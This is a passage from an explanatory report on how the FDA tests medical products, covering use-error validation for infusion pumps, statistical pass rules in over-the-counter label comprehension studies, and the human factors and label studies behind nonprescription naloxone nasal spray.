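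The corrections also gave nurses more to remember. Before a large rate increase, they should change the pump and tubing. If the delay could harm the patient, they should instead close a clamp, unload the tubing, shift it by half an inch, reload it and reopen the clamp. This workaround makes nurses repeat the loading step, which some of them may have been getting wrong. FDA's *Baxter Updates Instructions for Use for Novum IQ Large Volume Pump* also limits standby to two and a half hours for flow rates above 50 millilitres an hour, because tubing compressed for longer may deliver too little.

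### Other recalls

The BD Alaris system had a more straightforward use error. In February 2020 BD announced a recall covering five issues, including the possibility that users could enter the wrong figure when programming a custom drug concentration. FDA recorded device design as the cause of the whole recall. According to ONS Voice, the 774,000 units had been on the market in successive versions since July 2004. The recall is therefore weak evidence about pumps designed after FDA began to expect validation.

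Other equipment can create errors that a test of the pump alone would not reveal. Some hospitals send settings to Alaris pumps electronically, and a nurse accepts them at the bedside. In another Class I recall, FDA warned that a backlog of requests could cause outdated ones to reach the pump, with a different rate or dose from the current infusion. A nurse could mistakenly accept one, but that mistake would not arise in a test with one pump and a fast connection.

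The screen of Fresenius Kabi's Ivenix pump could freeze if a user entered a rate with two leading zeros and the rate exceeded the limits in the drug library, the hospital's list of permitted doses. MedTech Dive reported two serious injuries tied to the recall, which also covered a battery fault. AABB's *Class I Recall Issued for Fresenius Kabi Ivenix Large Volume Pump Software* (2026) says that the company told customers to install software version 5.10.2. FDA's *Fresenius Kabi Issues Correction for Ivenix Large Volume Infusion Pump* says that this version introduced a new fault, a false battery reading that could shut down an unplugged pump. MedWrench's *FDA Alerts* (2025) says that ICU Medical's Plum Duo could also stop responding after two particular sequences of programming and alarms. Fifteen nurses in a validation test are unlikely to hit on such sequences by chance, and systematic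 software testing is a better way to find them.

Nurses can also use a pump correctly and still give the wrong dose. Newsroom America's *FDA Updates BD Alaris Infusion Set Recall, Warns of Worse Pump Performance* (October 2026) reported that BD had overestimated how accurately Alaris pumps work with some types of tubing, especially at rates below 1 millilitre an hour. FDA warned that users might not recognise the pump as the cause of a change in the patient's condition. BD had reported no serious injuries or deaths by 19 August.

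Recall notices seldom describe the human factors testing done on a pump. The Novum IQ is unusual because the public record links loading the tubing to both a validation study and later reports of problems.

### Errors in simulation and on the ward

To find out how well a simulated test predicts errors, researchers would have to count mistakes on the same tasks, with the same device, both in the laboratory and in ordinary use. Most relevant studies cover only one of these settings.

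*A Summative Usability Evaluation of an Infusion Pump Through Simulation-Based Testing* (Wan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested a Chinese pump, the SLGO SP-200, in a laboratory set up as an intensive care unit. Twelve nurses received training on the pump and then performed 12 tasks. The researchers counted 36 failures, nine near misses and 79 cases of difficulty. Thirteen of the failures occurred while nurses were attaching the pump to its stand, and nine occurred in each of two programming tasks. Nobody failed to load the tubing. The nurses still rated the pump as easy to use and thought programming errors unlikely, which supports FDA's view that a manufacturer cannot rely on users' opinions. The study did not examine the pump's use in hospitals, so it cannot show which of these failures would recur there.

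A more realistic simulation does not necessarily reveal more errors. *Usability Evaluation Ecological Validity*, a 2024 study of a pain monitor, tested 30 people in both a simpler and a more realistic simulation. They made 17 errors in the simpler one and 14 in the realistic one, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Four types of error appeared in both, and a fifth only in the simpler one. This is some reassurance for manufacturers that cannot build a replica of a ward, but because both tests were simulations, the comparison does not show how well either predicts errors in real use.

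The review *Attributes of errors, facilitators, and barriers related to rate control* includes a 2018 study by Schnock that measured error rates in hospitals before and after an attempt to reduce them. The pump was running at the wrong rate in 5.1 per cent of cases before and 2.2 per cent after, a fall that was not statistically significant. If 15 test participants each programmed one infusion, all of them would get it right in 46 per cent of tests at the first error rate and 72 per cent at the second.

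Staff in Schnock's study also bypassed the smart pump, its drug library or both in more than 11 per cent of cases. People may be less likely to take that shortcut when they know they are being watched. Hospital maintenance matters too. Baxter's brochure cites a study in which 31 per cent of infusions started with an outdated drug library, whereas a manufacturer would normally test its pump with a current one.

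The usual test also leaves out much of the setting in which a pump is used. *Improved usability of a multi-infusion setup using a centralized control interface* notes that intensive care patients are often on more than six pumps at once, while earlier studies of new interfaces looked at individual pumps. *Human Factors Validation of Collaborative Medical Workflows* (2024) similarly objects that tests assign to one person work that several people often share. FDA accepts that simulation has limits. In a webinar, its staff said that some problems with certain home dialysis systems emerge only in actual use, so the manufacturer may need to test the device during a clinical study (FDA, 2016).

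Injury reports also cannot settle whether validation has made pumps safer. Reporting is voluntary for clinicians and patients, and Wan and colleagues cite research suggesting that real events far outnumber official reports. The number of infusions is also missing. FDA's white paper cites an estimate of over two million external pumps in American healthcare settings in 2006. That would mean roughly one report a year for every 180 pumps, but a pump may run many infusions in a year. Healthcare Purchasing News' *FDA/AAMI call for safety in infusion pumps* (2012) made the same point about the thousands of pumps that caused no incident. A rise in reports might mean more errors, more infusions or more diligent reporting.

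There is no good comparison group either. FDA raised its expectations for all new pumps at about the same time, and introduced inspections, assurance cases and software analysis along with the human factors recommendations. If pumps did become safer after 2010, it would be hard to say which change was responsible.

### A formality, or a reason to redesign

Critics can argue that validation comes too late to do much good. By then the manufacturer has a finished design and probably a launch date, so it has an incentive to attribute errors to the artificial test or to call them residual risk. FDA staff advise companies to consult the agency before the design is final, because changes are difficult afterwards. The manufacturer also lists the errors to look for, and *Usability Validation of Medical Devices* (Schiro et al.) reports problems both in searching for past use errors and in interpreting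 the results. An error missing from that list may never appear in a test scenario.

The choice of participants can also weaken the test. *Problems found in FDA medical device design guidance* (Healthcare Purchasing News, 2019) reports an argument by the consultancy Mauro Usability Science that manufacturers test too few people at the extremes of physical and mental ability, so a device may pass and still cause serious use errors among patients. This probably matters more for devices that patients use at home than for hospital pumps, which trained staff use, though a sample could also miss tired or newly qualified nurses.

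Defenders of the requirement can reply that it could make pumps safer even if the final test predicted very little, because most of the benefit comes earlier. A company that expects to report use errors to FDA has a reason to run early trials and fix the problems they reveal. The SLGO test revealed problems a designer could fix, such as on-screen terms that nurses did not understand. The automatic clamp on the Novum IQ is the kind of redesign defenders mean, since it removes a manual step, although Baxter's summary does not state whether user trials prompted it.

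The reply is plausible, but outsiders can hardly check it, because the results of early trials usually stay in company files. Baxter's figure of 350 hours shows how much testing it did, but not what it changed as a result. Modern pumps keep logs, which could supply the missing number of infusions. But a log records the rate a nurse entered and not the rate she intended, and it may not show that the tubing was slack. To find out whether passing the test predicts safe use, manufacturers would have to publish the errors from their validation tests, task by task, and someone would have to watch nurses do the same tasks on the ward.

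## The FDA test for over-the-counter drug labels

The public record on infusion pumps seldom shows how many test participants got a particular step right, but a label comprehension study is designed to produce that kind of number. Interviewers usually question 300 to 600 participants at market research sites around the country, according to an FDA briefing for its outside advisers (FDA, 2023). The method comes from the agency's 2010 guidance, which FDA still lists as final. The sponsor makes most of the important decisions before the first interview.

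### Choosing what to test

Nonprescription drugs in the United States carry a Drug Facts label, a panel with standard headings such as "Uses", "Do not use" and "Directions". *The Effectiveness of Nonprescription Drug Labels in the United States* (Catlin and Brass, 2018) notes that some products need a dozen or more separate messages on the label. The sponsor lists the messages that matter for safe and effective use, but does not have to test them all. From the list, it identifies the primary communication objectives, which are the messages that would have the most serious clinical consequences if misunderstood. For Drug X, the invented children's medicine, the dose would surely be a primary objective. Secondary objectives cover less critical matters, such as advice to follow a healthy diet.

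Each primary objective gets a target threshold, which secondary objectives don't need. Because the protocol fixes the list of primary objectives in advance, a sponsor cannot reclassify a message as secondary after finding that people misunderstood it. The sponsor could still make the test easier by naming few primary objectives, although FDA can object if the sponsor submits the protocol for advice.

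FDA recommends comparing versions of the label in small pilot studies before the main study. The main study normally has no comparison group, so it can show that a label meets its targets but not that another wording would do worse. Sponsors that depart from the standard Drug Facts format should test their version against that format.

### Finding people who read poorly

FDA typically asks that about a third of participants have limited literacy, the share it estimates for the whole population. Education level is a poor way to identify such people. FDA's *Comprehension for OTC Naloxone (CONFER) Pivotal Label Comprehension Study*, which tested a model label for a drug that reverses opioid overdoses, included 185 adults with low literacy. Of these, 134 had finished high school and one had a postgraduate degree.

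Sponsors therefore give every participant a reading test, usually the Rapid Estimate of Adult Literacy in Medicine (REALM), in which people read aloud from a list of 66 medical words. A score of about 60 or below counts as limited literacy and corresponds to a reading level of eighth grade (about age 13) or lower. The test is quick, but someone can pronounce a word without knowing what it means, and Catlin and Brass mention that researchers have questioned the validity of health literacy measures. If a label requires calculation, such as a weight-based dose, FDA suggests a different test that also covers numbers.

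The agency also advises sponsors to write labels at a fourth- or fifth-grade level, and never above eighth grade. Approved labels do not always meet that standard. In *The Familiar OTC Drug Facts Label*, Richardson analysed labels of drugs that had moved from prescription to nonprescription sale since 2001. Their average reading level was seventh grade, but about a quarter were at ninth grade or higher. Richardson heads PEGUS Research, a company that conducts label studies.

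Advertisements for a study should not describe the drug, since people might read up on it beforehand. Sponsors should exclude few people other than those who cannot read and understand English. The naloxone study also excluded anyone with health care training.

### Asking without giving away the answer

In one of FDA's examples of a leading question, Joe gets a rash, stops taking Drug X and goes to his doctor, and the interviewer asks whether this is okay. The question states the right action, so a participant who has understood nothing can answer correctly by agreeing. FDA's better version mentions only the rash and asks, "What should Joe do?"

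Multiple-choice questions have a similar weakness when one option is "talk to a doctor". People who do not know the answer tend to pick it because it seems responsible, so FDA advises against multiple choice in that situation. Elsewhere it recommends including "I don't know" as an option so that people do not have to guess. Questions should also not help participants answer later ones.

Sponsors may test comprehension with a written questionnaire or an interview. An interview is fairer to weak readers, who might understand the label but not a written question about it. But an interviewer might steer participants towards the answer, so FDA wants interviewers to follow a script, even when participants ask questions.

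Scenario questions do not suit every label. In the interview *FDA's Cohen on OTC naloxone labeling study* (Oakes, 2020), FDA's Barbara Cohen explained that such questions could not properly test whether people understood the order of several steps. For that part of the naloxone label, participants talked through what they would do while the interviewer ticked off the steps.

Interviewers record answers word for word, and the protocol specifies how to code them. In the naloxone study, coders rated both a participant's first answer and the reason the participant gave when asked "Why do you say that?" They then combined the two ratings:

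| Rating of the reason | First answer correct | First answer acceptable | First answer incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Correct | Correct | Correct, acceptable or incorrect |
| Acceptable | Acceptable | Acceptable | Acceptable or incorrect |
| Incorrect | Acceptable or incorrect | Acceptable or incorrect | Incorrect |

A correct guess could therefore lose credit if the reason was bad, and a wrong first answer could gain credit if the reason was good. FDA had set the rules beforehand, but four of the nine combinations still allowed judgement afterwards.

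Counting "acceptable" answers made a large difference. When asked what naloxone is for, 60 per cent of participants answered fully correctly, and 96.5 per cent gave an answer that was either correct or acceptable. The target was 80 per cent, so the message passed easily, but it would have fallen well short if only fully correct answers had counted. FDA had decided beforehand to count both, which is defensible because a rescuer may know enough to act without giving a complete answer. Still, a comprehension rate is hard to interpret without knowing the rules the coders followed.

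FDA's reviewers later checked the coding of three items for a tenth of the participants and found no problems. On another message, however, they found the contractor had accepted an answer it should have marked wrong. The guidance asks sponsors to analyse participants' own words alongside the percentages, because the two sometimes conflict.

### What it takes to pass

Suppose 400 people take part in a study and the target for one message is 90 per cent. If 368 of them (92 per cent) answer correctly, the message still fails, because the lower bound of the 95 per cent confidence interval is about 89 per cent.

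If 368 of 400 participants, or 92 per cent, answer correctly, a message with a 90 per cent target fails because FDA compares the target with the lower limit of the two-sided 95 per cent confidence interval, not the measured rate. Here the lower limit is about 89 per cent. The lower limit is roughly the lowest true rate of comprehension that is still plausible given the result. Under the exact method that FDA uses, if the true rate were equal to the lower limit, a sample would score this well or better only 2.5 per cent of the time. With 376 correct answers, or 94 per cent, the lower limit is about 91 per cent and the message passes. The lowest passing score is 372, or 93 per cent. In the naloxone study, which had 710 participants, 90.3 per cent gave a correct or acceptable answer on one message with a 90 per cent target, but the message failed because the lower limit was 87.9 per cent.

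A sponsor needs at least 36 people to support a 90 per cent claim, even if nobody makes a mistake. When everyone in a sample of *n* people answers correctly, the lower limit is 0.025^(1/*n*), which is just under 90 per cent for 35 people and just over 90 per cent for 36.

FDA recommends testing enough participants to give the label an 80 to 90 per cent chance of passing if people understand it as well as the sponsor expects. The table shows the chances of passing with 400 participants and a 90 per cent target.

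| True share of people who understand | Chance that one message passes | Chance that eight such messages all pass, if independent |
|---|---|---|
| 92% | 26% | Almost nil |
| 93% | 55% | Under 1% |
| 94% | 83% | 22% |
| 95% | 97% | 78% |

To be fairly sure of passing, the sponsor therefore needs a label that about 95 per cent of people understand. With a larger sample, that percentage could be lower.

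The last column matters because most studies have several primary objectives and must succeed on all of them, which makes them what statisticians call co-primary endpoints. If each of eight messages has a 90 per cent chance of passing, the chance that all eight pass is 0.9^8, or 43 per cent, assuming the results are independent. For an 80 per cent chance overall, each message would need about a 97 per cent chance.

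Results for different messages are correlated because the same people answer all the questions. In the naloxone study, participants who got the message about making an emergency call wrong scored about 13 per cent lower on the remaining messages. If some samples contain better readers than others, scores on all the messages tend to rise or fall together, which raises the chance that every message passes. That chance still cannot exceed the chance that the hardest message passes.

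Co-primary endpoints need no correction for multiple testing, because having to pass every one makes a false success less likely. FDA does ask sponsors to adjust the confidence intervals when they can claim success on any one of several messages, because each message adds a chance of passing by luck. If eight independent messages were all exactly at their targets, at least one would pass by luck about 18 per cent of the time.

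The intervals account only for chance. FDA acknowledges that these studies use convenience samples (people the research sites could easily recruit) rather than random samples of the population. If people who volunteer for consumer research are better than average at reading labels, the true rate could be below the lower limit.

The overall result can also hide poor comprehension among weak readers. In the example with 400 participants, a message can pass with 28 wrong answers. If about a third of participants, or 133 people, have limited literacy, all 28 errors could come from them. Only 79 per cent of that group would then understand a message that met its 90 per cent target. The naloxone study found a smaller gap. Overall, 91 per cent of participants understood the instruction to stay with the patient until help arrived, which passed its 85 per cent target, but only 83 per cent of the low-literacy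 group did. FDA asks sponsors to report such differences and to recruit enough weak readers to measure them, but its guidance does not require each group to meet the target separately.

### Who decides that 90 per cent is enough

The sponsor proposes the targets on clinical grounds, usually after discussion with FDA. The target for the most important messages is typically 90 per cent. FDA acted as the sponsor in the naloxone study and set targets of 90 per cent for calling emergency services, 85 per cent for the other steps in the rescue, and 80 per cent for knowing what the drug is for and recognising an overdose.

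This ranks the messages sensibly, but FDA's guidance has no formula for turning a degree of harm into a percentage. A clinician can explain why calling an ambulance matters more than knowing what the drug is for, but would find it harder to explain why the target should be 90 per cent rather than 87 or 95.

Two messages with the same comprehension rate can also carry very different risks. Suppose that a drug is dangerous for 2 per cent of its buyers and that 90 per cent of those buyers understand the warning. The remaining tenth, or 2 in every 1,000 buyers, are at risk. If 90 per cent of all buyers understand the dose, 100 in every 1,000 may take the wrong amount. A more careful approach would set each message's target according to how many people a misunderstanding could harm, and how badly.

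If a message misses its target, FDA reviewers consider what the failure would mean for patients and weigh it against the drug's benefits, rather than treating the target as an automatic "hard stop". A drug can therefore win approval even if its label study fails by its own criteria, as happened with the contraceptive Opill. Some flexibility is reasonable, since a patient's safety does not change between 89.9 and 90.1 per cent. The target still obliges the sponsor to commit to a standard beforehand and to explain a miss.

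### The European leaflet test

The European Union requires manufacturers to consult patients about the leaflet in a medicine's package, whether or not the medicine needs a prescription. The European Commission's 2009 readability guideline describes a test with two rounds of ten people. For each question, 90 per cent of participants should be able to find the information, and 90 per cent of those who find it should show that they understand it. Of 20 participants, about 18 should find the answer and 16 should understand it.

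Separating the two steps in the European test shows whether a label needs a better layout, because people cannot find a warning, or better wording, because they misread it. But the test gives only a rough estimate of how many people will succeed. If 16 of 20 participants succeed, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 56 to 94 per cent, and even 20 out of 20 would not meet FDA's rule for a 90 per cent target. Although the European test has a pass mark, its sample size is closer to that of FDA's device test, and both are better at finding faults than at proving that few people will make a mistake.

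### What published studies have found

People usually understand single facts on a label. Catlin and Brass cite a study of omeprazole, a heartburn drug, in which 95 per cent of participants understood that the dose was one tablet and 91 per cent understood that they should take it for 14 days. In *Pilot label comprehension study for an over-the-counter combined oral contraceptive pill*, at least 95 per cent of participants understood ten of the 11 primary messages. In *Comprehension of an Over-the-Counter Drug Facts Label Prototype*, Biggs, Ehrenreich and colleagues tested a label for abortion pills on 844 people aged 12 to 49, and ten of the 11 primary messages met their comprehension targets of 80 to 90 per cent.

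Instructions that apply only if something happens later seem to be harder to understand. In the study by Biggs and colleagues, the one message that failed told users to contact a health professional if they had little or no bleeding soon after taking the second drug, and only 79 per cent understood it. FDA's reviewers found that women reading a label for a progestin-only contraceptive did not adequately understand some of what they had to do after missing a tablet. Richardson sees the rigid label format as part of the problem. The contraceptive label has to give separate instructions for bleeding before use, expected changes during use and unexpected ones, and the standard headings have no natural place for advice to keep taking the pill and also talk to a doctor.

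The progestin-only label also shows that experts can interpret similar results differently. *Label comprehension study for a proposed over-the-counter progestin-only pill* reports that nine of 14 primary messages met the 90 per cent target and concludes that participants understood the label well. FDA, reviewing what appears to be the same study, counted seven and noted that the protocol had required success on all 14.

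Limited literacy lowers scores, but by varying amounts. In the naloxone study, the gap was about 5 to 20 percentage points, depending on the message. In the study by Biggs and colleagues, people with limited literacy met eight of the 11 targets, while the sample as a whole met ten. Careful writing can apparently make the gap small. *An Innovative Health Literacy Approach Designed to Improve Patient Understanding* describes a process for developing patient leaflets that its developers applied to 17 products and tested on 1,197 people. Average scores were at least 86 per cent in every group, including people with low health literacy. But an average score is a weaker standard than FDA's, because it can be high even when many people get a particular question wrong.

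Reading ability may not be the only skill that matters. *Association between health literacy and medication comprehension* found an average comprehension rate of 57.5 per cent for package inserts among 140 adults. Comprehension had no significant relationship with the basic, functional part of health literacy, but it was modestly related to how well people could communicate about health information and judge it critically. This is one small study, but it suggests that a word-reading test could miss some of the people who struggle with labels. Familiar vocabulary is also a problem. In *Health Literacy Level and Comprehension of Prescription and Nonprescription Drug Information*, Kim, Suh and colleagues (2022) found that 375 Korean adults misunderstood 20 per cent of the words on nonprescription labels.

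### From understanding to use

Researchers in a label comprehension study hand participants the label, but shoppers may not read it. Catlin and Brass cite surveys in which 48 per cent of people said they always read the directions before using a pain reliever, and 42 per cent said they read everything on the label of a medicine that was new to them. Richardson lists eight steps between seeing a label and the effect on the person's health, and comprehension is the third, after looking at the label and reading it carefully.

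In a study where people chose omeprazole and used it themselves, 19 per cent did not meet all six of the label's criteria for taking it, and 21 per cent did not follow the recommended course. Part of the contrast with the comprehension results may arise because even careful readers have to combine several facts at once. If people apply each of six criteria correctly 95 per cent of the time, independently of the others, only 74 per cent will get all six right.

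FDA uses two further kinds of study for this reason. One is the self-selection study, in which the interviewer asks about participants' medical history only after they have decided whether they could take the drug, because asking earlier would remind them of conditions they might otherwise overlook. FDA's *Self-Selection Studies for Nonprescription Drug Products* (2013) lets sponsors treat some apparent errors as correct if the protocol allows for them. For example, a 54-year-old might choose a drug meant for people 55 and over, but explain that they know the limit and will turn 55 within a month.

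The success rate depends heavily on which participants are counted. In a study of 1,000 people, 50 might have a disease that makes the drug dangerous. If 25 of those 50 decided to take it and everyone else chose correctly, the overall success rate would be 97.5 per cent, although half of the people at risk chose wrongly. FDA therefore often wants the rate among people who should not take the drug, typically with a target of 90 per cent. A sponsor may have to recruit these people separately because a general sample would contain too few.

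An actual use study, in which people take the drug home, comes closest to real life, but participants sign consent forms, keep diaries and speak to study nurses, all of which can remind them to follow the directions. Catlin and Brass suggest treating the results of all three kinds of study as idealised estimates. People's knowledge can be much poorer after a drug is approved. In one study they cite, only about 24 per cent of people using products with acetaminophen, a common painkiller that can damage the liver in overdose, knew both that their product contained it and that they should not take two such products together. The rest were more likely to depart from the directions, so comprehension matters for behaviour, although it does not guarantee that people will use a drug correctly.

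Bloomberg Government's *Pharma Seeks Relaxed FDA Oversight to Move Drugs to Over Counter* (2026) reports that Perrigo, which makes nonprescription medicines, wants FDA to accept comprehension data as sufficient evidence that consumers can choose and use a drug safely. The omeprazole results are a good reason not to make that a general rule, though it might be reasonable for a drug with a simple dose and few people who must avoid it. The US Chamber of Commerce complains instead that FDA's requirements for consumer studies are not always clear or consistently applied, according to RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals. A new law requires FDA to issue guidance by May 2027 that makes the process of moving drugs to nonprescription sale clearer and more predictable, according to the law firm Hogan Lovells.

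## Naloxone, a drug and device tested for use in an emergency

Naloxone reverses an opioid overdose by displacing the opioid from receptors in the brain, so the person can breathe again. Someone who has overdosed is usually unresponsive, so a relative, friend or stranger has to give the drug, often with no training and little time. Narcan, a nasal spray from Emergent BioSolutions, became available by prescription in the United States in 2016. In 2023 it became the first naloxone product that Americans could buy without a prescription.

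FDA wanted evidence from both label comprehension and human factors testing, because a rescuer has to understand the label and operate the spray. The label explains how to recognise an overdose and which steps to take in what order. Emergent's prescription spray had already done well in a human factors study with 53 untrained adults and adolescents. But people who got naloxone on prescription or from a community programme could get instruction, whereas a shopper has only the package. Emergent had designed a new carton for shops, and FDA treated it as a new user interface even though the spray inside was the same.

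### A label written by the regulator

Naloxone makers had told FDA that the need for consumer studies deterred them from seeking nonprescription approval. Many were small companies with no experience of nonprescription drugs, FDA's Barbara Cohen told Oakes. Meanwhile, yearly deaths from opioid overdoses had doubled, from about 21,000 in 2010 to 42,000 in 2016. FDA therefore wrote a model label itself, which it had never done before, and paid contractors to test it. Any company could then use the label and test only the parts specific to its own product. *FDA initiative for drug facts label for over-the-counter naloxone* (Cohen, Mahoney and colleagues, 2020), published in the New England Journal of Medicine, describes the work.

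The drafting team consulted addiction specialists and cut the prescribing information down to what a buyer needs to choose the product and what a rescuer needs in an emergency. The directions had five steps, each with a simple picture: check the person, give a dose, call 911, watch and give more doses, and stay until help arrives. Step 2 contained only placeholder instructions, because a nasal spray and an auto-injector work differently.

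FDA tested the label in three stages. Interviewers first discussed drafts one to one with members of the public and people recovering from substance abuse, and the team revised the label in response. A pilot study then tested the questions and helped set the sample size. For the main study, in the summer of 2018, the contractors RTI International and Concentrics Research interviewed 710 people: 430 adults who used opioids or knew someone who did, 140 adolescents aged 15 to 17, and 140 other adults. A third of them had limited literacy.

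The table shows the results for the eight primary objectives. The lower limit has to reach the target, as in other label studies.

| Message | Target | All participants (lower limit) | Limited literacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check for a suspected overdose | 85% | 95.8% (94.0%) | 91.6% |
| Give the first dose | 85% | 98.2% (96.9%) | 94.9% |
| Call 911 immediately | 90% | 90.3% (87.9%) | 81.4% |
| All of the first three steps | 85% | 81.1% (78.0%) | 67.5% |
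| Repeat doses every few minutes | 85% | 93.8% (91.8%) | 86.9% |
| Stay until help arrives | 85% | 91.1% (88.8%) | 83.1% |
| What the drug is for | 80% | 96.5% (94.9%) | 93.2% |
| Signs of an overdose | 80% | 94.5% (92.6%) | 87.3% |

Two objectives missed their targets, mainly because of the instruction to call 911. Of the 69 people who got that instruction wrong, 25 never mentioned calling. The other 44 would have called only after waiting, only if the person woke up, or only if the person didn't wake up. Either mistake could be fatal, because naloxone can wear off before the opioid does, and an unconscious person may have another condition that naloxone cannot treat.

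A separate team of FDA reviewers, who had not been directly involved in running the study, argued that people understood the message better than the score suggested. The coding had been strict, and the reviewers thought three of the wrong answers should have counted as right. They also found that some of the 69 (22 people, by FDA's figures) had mentioned calling 911 in answer to other questions. The message needed 655 correct answers to pass and received 641, so it would have passed if all 22 had counted. But someone who mentioned 911 in another answer may not have understood that the call should come straight after the first dose.

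The reviewers also noted that people who already knew about naloxone, and who seemed more likely to buy it, scored higher, at 92.5 per cent. Even this group would have missed the target, because with only 385 people its lower confidence limit would have been about 89 per cent.

Their best argument was that if rescuers give naloxone and most of them call 911, many people who would otherwise have had no naloxone will survive. On that basis FDA accepted a lower limit of 88 per cent. It asked companies to look for clearer wording but allowed them to use the tested text if they found nothing better. Emergent adopted Steps 1, 3, 4 and 5 word for word.

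### A simulated overdose

PEGUS Research, the contractor that ran Emergent's human factors study, tested 71 people in March 2021. They were 18 adults from the general population, 19 adolescents aged 15 to 17, 16 adults who used opioids, and 18 friends, relatives or carers of people who did. Three-quarters had never heard of naloxone.

Sarah Farnsworth, who led the study, described the set-up to FDA's advisers, according to the meeting transcript (FDA, 2023). Each participant entered a room where an action film played loudly and a manikin, representing an unresponsive family member, lay in bed. A carton with two water-filled sprays was on the nightstand. An interviewer watched and scored each step, a second reviewer scored the recording, and a third settled any disagreements. Participants who got a step wrong then answered questions about it, so the researchers could tell whether they had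 misunderstood the label or had understood it and still made a mistake.

Emergent BioSolutions' *Rx-to-OTC switch for NARCAN® (naloxone HCl) Nasal Spray 4 mg* (2023) lists three critical tasks, all in Step 2, with numerical targets like those in a label study. The target was 85 per cent for holding the spray with a thumb on the plunger and 90 per cent for inserting the nozzle into a nostril, and 69 of the 71 participants succeeded at each. The target for pressing the plunger was also 90 per cent. Sixty-six participants did it correctly, and Emergent gave credit to one more for a correct answer afterwards. That made 94.4 per cent, but the task missed its target because the lower confidence limit was 86.4 per cent.

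Numerical targets suited this study badly. With 71 participants, a 90 per cent target allows only two failures, so a task that 97 per cent of people could perform would still miss it more than a third of the time. FDA objected for a different reason. Emergent had reported percentages but had left out near misses and, for many errors, the causes and the participants' own explanations, which are what a human factors test is supposed to supply. FDA had to request them. It then counted the following problems:

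| Step | Use errors | Close calls | Difficulties | Most common use error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2. Give the first dose | 5 | 2 | 9 | Handling the spray incorrectly |
| 3. Call 911 | 10 | 5 | 0 | Calling before the first dose |
| 4. Watch and give more doses | 12 | 0 | 0 | Not waiting two to three minutes |

FDA traced several of these problems to the carton, which had Steps 1 and 2 on a side panel and Steps 3 to 5 on the back. Some participants turned to the back first and started at Step 3. One put the nozzle in the manikin's nostril and took another 45 seconds to find the instruction to press the plunger. Four others called 911 first but corrected themselves when they found the right panel.

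Emergent blamed many of the other errors on the simulation or on instinct. This is plausible for the ten people who did not wait between doses, since several said they had imagined the time passing. It is less convincing for an adolescent who held the spray upside down. Emergent suggested that the participant had not engaged with the exercise, but the participant explained, "It just didn't say what direction to put it in." FDA took this explanation seriously, noting that the prescription instructions had two pictures of the correct grip, while the new carton showed the hand at a different and possibly less clear angle. In another case, an adolescent squeezed the spray without pushing the plunger, and nobody could establish why because the interviewer had not asked enough questions.

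FDA also criticised the design of the study, which Emergent had run without asking the agency to comment on the protocol. Nobody under 15 took part, although FDA thought children as young as ten might have to use the spray. Interviewers told participants to use the package directions and invited them to describe their actions aloud, both against FDA's advice.

The most serious criticism was that participants had unlimited time to study the package before they began. Farnsworth replied that the study report had described this badly and that nobody had told participants to take as long as they liked. On average they gave the first dose after 76 seconds, and the slowest took 164 seconds. These times suggest that most people did not study the carton for long. But Emergent's briefing document describes participants reviewing the package before the demonstration, so it is not entirely clear when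 the timing started.

### The redesigned carton

After the study, Emergent moved Steps 1 and 2 to the back of the carton and Steps 3 to 5 to the side, but did not test the new layout. FDA worried that rescuers would now give the first dose and overlook the steps on the side. It suggested printing all five steps on one panel and putting a short guide inside each spray's blister pack, because some people would throw away the box and carry only the spray.

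Emergent presented a carton with these changes at the advisory committee meeting on 15 February 2023. Citeline's *Green Light For First OTC Naloxone In US* reported that the box was about 45 per cent larger and that no one had tested this design in a human factors study either. FDA would normally have expected a retest.

The committee members considered the study "less than optimal", according to FDA's *Final Summary Minutes of the Joint Meeting* (2023). Several would have liked another study, covering the new carton and children aged 10 to 14, but they did not want to delay approval for it and acknowledged that FDA could not require one after approval. One member argued that putting the steps in order on a single panel could only help. All 19 voted that the product's benefits and risks supported nonprescription sale, and the minutes summarise the consensus as "don't let perfect be the enemy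 of good". FDA approved the spray six weeks later.

The committee's decision was reasonable given the choice it faced. Opioid overdoses killed almost 81,000 Americans in 2021. If nonprescription naloxone could prevent even 1 per cent of deaths on that scale, a three-month delay would mean about 200 more deaths. Naloxone also has essentially no effect on someone who has not taken opioids, so a rescuer who gives it by mistake is unlikely to do harm. And the redesign corrected a fault with an obvious cause, whereas many use errors have several possible explanations.

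But the urgency in February 2023 does not explain why Emergent had not tested a new carton earlier. In the 18 months between running the study in March 2021 and applying to FDA in September 2022, it could have repeated the simulation with the revised layout, and might have discovered the problem that FDA's reviewers later predicted. FDA said in its approval announcement that the manufacturer had shown that consumers can understand how to use the drug safely and effectively. That is a fair summary of the overall evidence, but no study had shown it for the redesigned carton.

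### Different tests, different mistakes

People made nearly opposite mistakes about calling 911 in the two studies. When they talked through the label, those who got this step wrong said they would call too late or didn't mention calling at all. In the simulated emergency, all but one of the 71 participants called or said they would. Most of those who got the step wrong called too early, before giving naloxone. Emergent attributed five of these errors to instinct.

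Calling early is not clearly a mistake. One committee member thought it could be a valid first step, because the operator might explain how to use the spray. Another feared that the rescuer would lose time waiting for someone to answer. The members also suggested telling a second person, if there is one, to call while the first gives the dose. This question would have been hard to discover in a label study, because people sitting in an interview room have no urge to call.

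The label study also could not have revealed the fault in the carton, because participants read the label on a flat sheet of paper with all five steps in view. The wording passed almost every test, and 83 per cent of participants said the label was easy to navigate. When Emergent later wrapped the wording around a box, some people read it in the wrong order.

One woman in the simulation understood the dosing instructions but did not follow them, giving the first dose but never the second. She seemed to become upset at the thought that the overdose was real, put down the box and tried other ways of reviving the patient, such as mouth-to-mouth. When the interviewer questioned her afterwards, she correctly explained that a rescuer should give a dose every two to three minutes, so she would probably have passed a label study.

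The label study was better at showing how many people misunderstood each message, and who they were. It had 237 participants of limited literacy, enough to show that only about two-thirds of this group knew all of the first three steps. All 21 such participants in Emergent's study performed the three critical tasks correctly, but with so few people, that result is compatible with a true failure rate of about 13 per cent.

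FDA also examined 71 reports of medication errors with naloxone nasal sprays from the years when they were sold by prescription. In 58 of them, someone had used the spray for the wrong purpose, for example because they mistook it for an allergy or sinus treatment. Neither study was likely to produce this mistake, because participants had the label in front of them and a reason to read it, whereas some of these patients had noticed only that the product was a nasal spray. FDA expected the problem to be smaller in shops, where customers choose the product themselves, but still recommended displaying the product's purpose prominently.

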